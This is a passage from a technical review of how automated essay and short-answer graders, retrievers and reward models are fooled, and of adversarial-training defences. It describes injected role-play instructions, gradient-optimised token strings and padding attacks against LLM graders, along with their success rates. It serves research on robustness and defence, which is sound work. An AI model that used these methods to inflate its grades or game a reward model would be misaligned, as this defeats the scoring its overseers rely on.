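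The paper's figures imply that PIGuard also wrongly flagged about 0.4% of unaltered answers in the test with hand-written instructions. If 100 out of 10,000 students cheated this way, it would catch about 94 of them and flag nearly 40 honest students. An exam board would need a person to check each flagged answer.

The study didn't test any defence that involves fine-tuning the grader, and the researchers leave that for future work.

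### What general instruction training does

All five of those graders had been trained to follow instructions, which may be what makes injection possible. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *GradingAttack*. They asked seven open models to judge short answers as correct or incorrect. The seven included Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, and its instruction-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

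The researchers tried two attacks on each version of the grader: a fixed text telling it to play a game in which it had to call the answer correct, and a string of 20 tokens that a search program had optimised using the model's gradients. With both attacks, the Instruct version was easier to fool than the version without instruction training on all five sets of questions. The role-play text succeeded 53% to 81% of the time against the Instruct version and 0.3% to 8.1% against the other. The optimised string succeeded 8.4% to 22.7% of the time against the Instruct version and 1.6% to 6.7% against the other.

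This is the closest available test of a grader before and after further training, but that training taught the model to follow instructions in general, not to grade. The study also counted an attack as successful when the model's output contained the verdict the attacker wanted. A model without instruction training may often fail to give any clear verdict, which would make it look more resistant than it is. Language models also wrote the "student" answers in four of the five sets.

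Some of the success rates are also higher than a student could expect. The main results appear to come from placing the role-play text at the end of the whole grading prompt, a position a student doesn't control. In a test on one set of questions, the success rate was 49.3% there, 29.5% directly after the student's answer and 14.8% directly before it.

The findings fit the earlier results on Jatmo, where the most vulnerable model was also the one that had learned to follow instructions.

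### A weakness traced to the format of the training data

An earlier paper, *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (Yamamura and Ganguli, 2024), shows how a small detail of instruction training can create a weakness. In its experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct graded school essays from the ASAP collection, using prompts that included the rubric and one example essay for each possible score.

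They first looked for signs of the score inside the model. For each essay, they recorded x, the 4,096 numbers in the model's middle layer at the end of the input, and trained a simple formula to predict the score from them:

predicted values for each score = Wx + b

The predictions correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with the scores the model later gave. The score was largely fixed before the model wrote any analysis, even though the prompt asked for the analysis first.

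The row of W for the top score shows which pattern of numbers goes with a high mark. This row was similar across essay questions and prompts, so the researchers averaged four such rows into one target, w. They then searched for short strings of tokens that would maximize x · w when added to an essay. Because the search targeted the model's internal numbers rather than a particular output, the strings could work with grading formats the attacker had never seen.

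The strings raised scores on new essay questions and also worked on other models, including Gemini 1.5 and versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters, though they usually worked less well on larger models. They helped good essays more reliably than poor ones and sometimes lowered the scores of poor essays, so using them would be risky for the students with the most reason to cheat.

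The three best strings all contained an ordinary word that Llama's chat format uses to mark the start of the user's turn. Yamamura and Ganguli suspected that the word made the model treat what followed as the user's own opinion instead of part of the essay. To test this, they fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B model twice on the same two million or so conversations. They kept the normal format for one version and replaced the word with a special symbol that never appears in ordinary text for the other.

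The strings raised scores far less with the special symbol. The two versions had the same pretraining, conversations and training settings, and the researchers tested them on the same essays, so the change of format is very likely the cause. This doesn't show that the second version is robust in general, because the strings came from a search against a model trained with the normal format. A new search against the second version might find others that work.

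This comparison shows that two models with the same amount of fine-tuning can differ greatly in how easily a given attack fools them. It can't show whether fine-tuning made Llama easier to fool, because both models were fine-tuned.

### Fine-tuned and prompted graders, attack by attack

The next table compares the evidence for five attacks. "Tested" means researchers tried the attack on that kind of grader. "Confounded" means they tried it, but something else about the grader or the attack could explain the result. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here tried it on that kind of grader.

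| Attack | Fine-tuned scorers | Prompted graders |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | **Tested.** DeBERTa's scores rose by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. | **Confounded.** Scores fell by 0.29 on a scale of 1 to 5, but on short answers and with a trained regression. |
| Irrelevant padding | **Tested,** with small additions only. A paragraph of empty prose lowered DeBERTa's scores by 0.05. | **Confounded.** Almost no change in the scorer with the regression. Longer answers usually lost marks against a reference answer, but their content had changed too. |
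| Off-topic text | **Confounded.** A scorer using BERT gave high marks to fluent nonsense, but its handcrafted features may be to blame. | **Confounded.** Scores fell by 0.73 to 1.42, in the scorer with the regression. |
| Misspelling | **Untested.** | **Confounded.** Scores fell by at most 0.13 with up to 30% of characters altered, in the scorer with the regression. |
| Injected instructions | **Untested** on essay scorers. | **Tested.** Scores rose for 56.9% of answers in one study and by 6.43 points out of 27 in another. |

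No attack has been cleanly tested on both prompted and fine-tuned graders, though duplication comes closest. Silveira and colleagues found that prompted Gemini marked down repeated copies of a stock conclusion while fine-tuned BERT rewarded them, but this result comes from a single fake essay.

The evidence on off-topic text is even weaker, since fluent nonsense is a different problem from a sensible answer to the wrong question. Older trained scorers also handled irrelevant material badly. One of the five that Kabra and colleagues tested, a network, raised the scores of about half the altered essays, by around 30% on average. But none of this shows how DeBERTa would score a good essay on the wrong topic. An easy way to find out would be to give each test essay to a scorer trained for a different question.

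Even a clean comparison on misspelling would be hard to interpret, because an essay scorer should take marks off for poor spelling and Acuity's scorer should not. Researchers would have to check whether a scorer takes off as much as a human marker would, not whether its score stays the same.

Prompted and fine-tuned graders are most likely to differ in how they respond to injected instructions, since a scorer with a classification head treats an injected instruction as more text to score. The risk is greater for an instruction-trained model that developers fine-tune to write the score as text, because it may still follow instructions. None of the studies discussed here tests either kind of fine-tuned essay scorer with injected instructions.

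A limited search found no study that attacks the same model on the same essays before and after fine-tuning it to score them. Separate studies have done parts of this work. Choi and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to score essays, Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to score them, and Yamamura and Ganguli attacked prompted Llama graders. Researchers could combine these methods by scoring a set of essays with one Llama model, fine-tuning it on human marks for other essays, and scoring the first set again. Both rounds could use the same duplicated essays and injected instructions, but not the same optimised strings. The researchers should also score the unaltered essays twice to measure how much the marks change without an attack.

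## Training methods that try to keep both accuracy and robustness

Until someone runs that test, we can also judge the claim by looking at defences. If a training method makes a classifier harder to fool without making it less accurate, then the robustness lost in ordinary fine-tuning is not necessary for accuracy. Results from fill-in-the-blank templates and Dong and colleagues' information term already suggest that the loss is avoidable. Researchers have studied adversarial training more widely, and its results depend a good deal on the attack.

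### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues started with classifiers that they had already fine-tuned in the ordinary way, then put them through repeated rounds of three steps:

1. Attack 200 training texts, using the current version of the classifier, and add the altered texts to a pool. Each altered text keeps the correct label of its original.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and from the unaltered training data. The first round uses 200 altered texts and 800 unaltered ones. From the fourth round on, the proportions are reversed.
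3. Train the classifier on these 1,000 texts, then attack it again.

The repetition matters because each round of training removes some weaknesses, so the next attack has to find others. The researchers also lengthened the attack's search as training went on, because a fixed-length search soon found almost nothing.

The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to choose them. After five rounds of training, its success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

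These classifiers resisted the attack without losing accuracy. But this attack is easy to defend against in principle, because it leaves the original text intact. A classifier could ignore the added tokens and lose nothing, so the separation argument applies. Synonym swaps are harder to defend against because they change the words the classifier needs to read.

The training's protection also depended on where the ten tokens appeared. Models of every size remained vulnerable when the researchers put them at the start of a text. The classifiers had probably learned, in part, to give less weight to the end of a text.

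### Changing words or changing vectors

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Attacks such as TextFooler and GCG change the tokens, so they have to search through many possible replacements. A cheaper form of adversarial training leaves the tokens alone and adds a small disturbance, δ, to their vectors. Training then lowers

loss on x + loss on (x + δ), where the length of δ is at most ε

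Here x stands for the vectors of the original text. The gradients show which direction of δ increases the model's error most, so one step is often enough to find a useful disturbance. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD) because it projects δ back to the limit ε whenever a step exceeds it.

The altered vectors usually don't match any real words, and a small change can't represent a new sentence. This training may therefore protect a model against small edits but do little against added text.

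### A small dose of adversarial examples for BERT

Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. They also trained a second version with adversarial examples as 10% of the training data, far below the 80% that Howe and colleagues reached. They tested both versions with A2T, the gradient-based synonym attack, right after training on each dataset and again at the end. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

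| Dataset and time of test | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, just after training on it | 78.1% → 75.8% | 30.6% → 33.9% | 54.3% → 50.3% |
| Political bias, just after training on it | 69.5% → 69.2% | 34.3% → 30.4% | 45.6% → 48.2% |
| Gender bias, just after training on it | 70.9% → 68.8% | 30.5% → 29.6% | 50.3% → 48.4% |
| Hate speech, at the end | 69.9% → 69.8% | 21.6% → 25.3% | 55.0% → 52.5% |
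| Political bias, at the end | 62.4% → 68.2% | 29.7% → 28.2% | 45.2% → 48.9% |
| Gender bias, at the end | 70.6% → 68.6% | 33.1% → 26.4% | 47.3% → 50.3% |

Clean accuracy fell in five of the six tests, though in two of them by less than half a point. On hate speech, the first dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by more than three points in both tests and accuracy under attack fell, although the paper concludes that adversarial training lowered the ASR, especially on that dataset. Adversarial training helped against the attack in both tests only on the political bias dataset, where by the end it had also preserved nearly six points of clean accuracy.

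Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Gender bias was the last task, so both of its tests should measure the same finished model, but their attack success rates differ by 2.6 points with ordinary training and 3.2 points with adversarial training. Only the 6.7-point drop for gender bias in the final test is clearly larger than these gaps, and the earlier test shows a drop of less than one point.

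The paper's appendix extends the experiment to seven models and to TextFooler, but its figures can't support its conclusion that larger models gain more from adversarial training. With ordinary training, BERT-large's accuracy under A2T is exactly 7.34 points higher than BERT's in all six tests, which separate measurements would almost never produce. BERT's accuracy is exactly 23.83 points higher under A2T than under TextFooler, again in all six. The TextFooler results for GPT-2 large are identical with and without adversarial training. The BERT figures in the table above also appear in this appendix, so they deserve some caution too.

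### Search engines and reward models

Stronger evidence comes from models that score texts, as essay scorers do. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) fine-tuned three kinds: retrievers, which find passages in a large collection that match a search query; rerankers, which put a short list of passages in order; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The models had about 110 million, 600 million and 3 billion weights.

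In three of the attacks, a search program edited a bad text until it outscored the good ones. The first attack made random typing errors and word changes, the second swapped tokens using the model's gradients, and the third swapped in words that were plausible according to another language model. Each tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The other two attacks inserted text. One put an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the score rose at all. The other pasted the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeded if that passage then ranked first.

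For edits to the text, the researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

If an edit raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, where the weight w sets how much robustness counts in training. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty. The same rule would suit an essay scorer, since pasting an essay in twice should never raise its mark.

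The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a combined method that used random edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text and PGD. The combined method never trained on the plausible word swaps, so those swaps test whether its protection carries over to an unseen attack. A failed attack counts as 512 steps in the average.

| Test | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits, ASR | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
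| Random edits, average steps | 63 → 163 | 122 → 273 | 98 → 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps, ASR | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps, average steps | 16 → 24 | 62 → 151 | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible swaps (unseen), ASR | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Plausible swaps (unseen), average steps | 34 → 44 | 88 → 116 | 49 → 83 |
| Unrelated sentence, ASR | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
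| Pasted query, ASR | 4.3% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 0.03% | – |
| Ordinary performance, out of 100 | 57.0 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 62.4 | 63.3 → 62.9 |

Robustness improved on almost every test, while ordinary performance rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the third. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained the same way also improved, from 66.9 to 67.8. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore left these models easier to fool than necessary.

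A small trade-off may still remain. PGD alone raised the retriever's ordinary performance to 58.1, slightly above the combined method's 57.7, so a developer who cared only about search quality would choose it. But it left the retriever nearly as vulnerable to inserted sentences as before (28.2%).

Training against one kind of attack often did not protect against another. Training the reranker on inserted text cut the success rate of inserting unrelated sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but gradient-guided swaps then worked every time and needed fewer steps. Training it on random edits made it harder to fool with those edits but slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. The reward model was an exception, since training it on inserted text also made it harder to fool with edits. Against the plausible swaps, the combined method made attacks take longer but rarely stopped them.

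Tamber and colleagues also show how a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. They trained a retriever heavily against random edits, then attacked it with a shortened search that used only 128 steps and fewer candidates. The attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% against the ordinary retriever. With the full search, the rates rose to 78.0% and 99.7%.

Reward models come under adversarial pressure in normal use, because a chatbot in training drifts towards whatever earns a high score. In one study, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with an adversarially trained one. In one pair of runs, another language model preferred answers from the chatbot trained with the adversarially trained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons, and the other chatbot's answers in 42.6%. This modest gain suggests that the added robustness is useful beyond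 the attacks the researchers designed.

### Random letters that earned marks

Automated scoring of short answers provides an example of a real conflict between accuracy and robustness. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, generated 25,000 nonsense answers to ten school questions in science and English. They submitted them to two scorers trained on real student answers, neither of which was a fine-tuned language model. One was a classifier that counts short sequences of letters and words, and the other was a recurrent network.

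A sound scorer would give every nonsense answer zero. The letter-and-word classifier gave zero to about 77% of them and the network to only 53%, although the network agreed better with human markers (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.67). Each scorer had one question on which it gave marks to more than 90% of random letter strings. On a chemistry question, the string in the paper's title got full marks.

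The letter-and-word classifier had learned that letter pairs such as "ns", "nv" and "kg" predict a good answer. "ns" and "nv" occur in words like "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a useful unit. These pairs are non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but the classifier uses shared letter sequences to recognise misspellings that should still get credit, such as "bambboo" for "bamboo".

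Removing letter sequences and single words from the classifier's features made it reject nearly all nonsense of most kinds, but it became less accurate on real answers and still accepted some nonsense built from longer word sequences. Adding features for sentence structure raised the rejection rate by less than two points. Adversarial training offered the best balance. After the researchers added 1,000 answers with their words in random order to the training data, the classifier rejected most nonsense, including kinds it had not trained on, with the smallest loss of accuracy.

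This trade-off arises because the scorer uses the same letter pairs to decide whether to forgive a misspelling and whether to reject a string of random letters. The trade-off is not inherent in the task, since a human teacher can do both.

### Why a filter is not a cure

A developer can also leave the scorer unchanged and first run answers through a filter that sends suspicious ones to a human marker. Ding and colleagues tried a filter that flagged an answer when more than 86% of its words were not in a dictionary. It caught random letters well, but it also flagged about 3.6% of real answers. A filter that flagged any answer containing a word absent from the training answers caught more nonsense but flagged over half of the real answers.

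A dictionary filter can't catch nonsense made of real words. A correct answer with its words shuffled will pass the filter, and the scorer still gives marks for the right words in any order.

Duplicate detection has the same limit for essay scorers such as DeBERTa. It blocks repeated text but doesn't change the scorer's weights, so a student can still raise the score by padding the essay with reworded versions of the same sentences.

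Training the scorer on doubled essays, each labelled with its original mark, would change its weights, but it might learn only to spot repetition. To find out whether it had stopped rewarding padding in general, researchers would have to test it with a kind it had not seen in training.

### Bluffing in a medical exam

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* includes a test of this kind on ACTA, a system that marks short answers in medical exams, such as the name of a disease. ACTA uses a fine-tuned relative of BERT to find the human-marked answer most similar to a new one. If the two are similar enough, it gives the new answer the same mark.

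The researchers simulated three strategies for students who don't know the answer: copying words from the question, summarising the case, and listing right and wrong answers together. The exam's rules count such mixed answers as wrong. The table shows how often each strategy earned a mark. The ensemble combines ACTA with other BERT-type models trained on medical and scientific text, and a regression sets each model's weight.

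| Strategy | ACTA, no defence | ACTA, trained on all three | ACTA, trained on the other two | Ensemble, trained on all three | Ensemble, trained on the other two | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 1% |

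Adversarial training worked well and barely reduced performance on real answers. ACTA's F1 score, which balances wrongly accepted answers against wrongly rejected ones, stayed at about 0.98 out of 1. The ensemble added little, since the difference between 4.1% and 3.5% on mixed answers is about one answer in the test set.

Training protected ACTA against two of the strategies even when it had not included them, but not against copied words. The large drop for mixed answers is surprising, since neither of the other strategies closely resembles them. Answer length may explain it. Correct answers are usually a few words long, while nearly all the simulated ones count as wrong and many are longer, so ACTA may have learned to mark long answers wrong. If so, training replaced one shortcut with another, and a student who gives a long but correct answer could lose the mark. The study doesn't test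 this, and an average over all real answers could hide such errors.

The GPT-4 column allows a rare comparison between a fine-tuned scorer, ACTA, and a prompted one on the same strategies. Without a defence, ACTA was far easier to fool than GPT-4 with summaries and mixed answers, but harder to fool with copied words. Adversarial training removed most of ACTA's disadvantage. GPT-4 marked 93% of real answers correctly, so it seems less accurate than ACTA, although the two accuracy measures differ. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 100 answers of each kind, and the two models also differ in size and design.

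### Do larger models gain more?

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned more from each adversarial example and needed fewer rounds of training than smaller models to reach the same attack success rate. But each round took so much more computing power that the larger models used more in total. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during training but didn't extend it.

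Model size helped more when the attack appeared in a different position than in training. After training on attacks at the end of a text, the larger models kept most of their protection when the added tokens came 90% of the way through, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Smaller models benefited more from training on weak attacks. Training on random tokens lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from above 95% to below 75% for small models, but helped large ones much less.

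The researchers also measured how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against each model. Whenever the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep that success rate. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested when both sides used more computing power.

That advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually pass to defenders. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion weights and from attacks that add a few tokens to a text. Making a model larger does not replace adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three published reward models from one family that, as far as they knew, had no such training. The 3-billion-weight model was harder to fool with edits than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones, and unrelated sentences raised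 scores most often in the 8-billion model.
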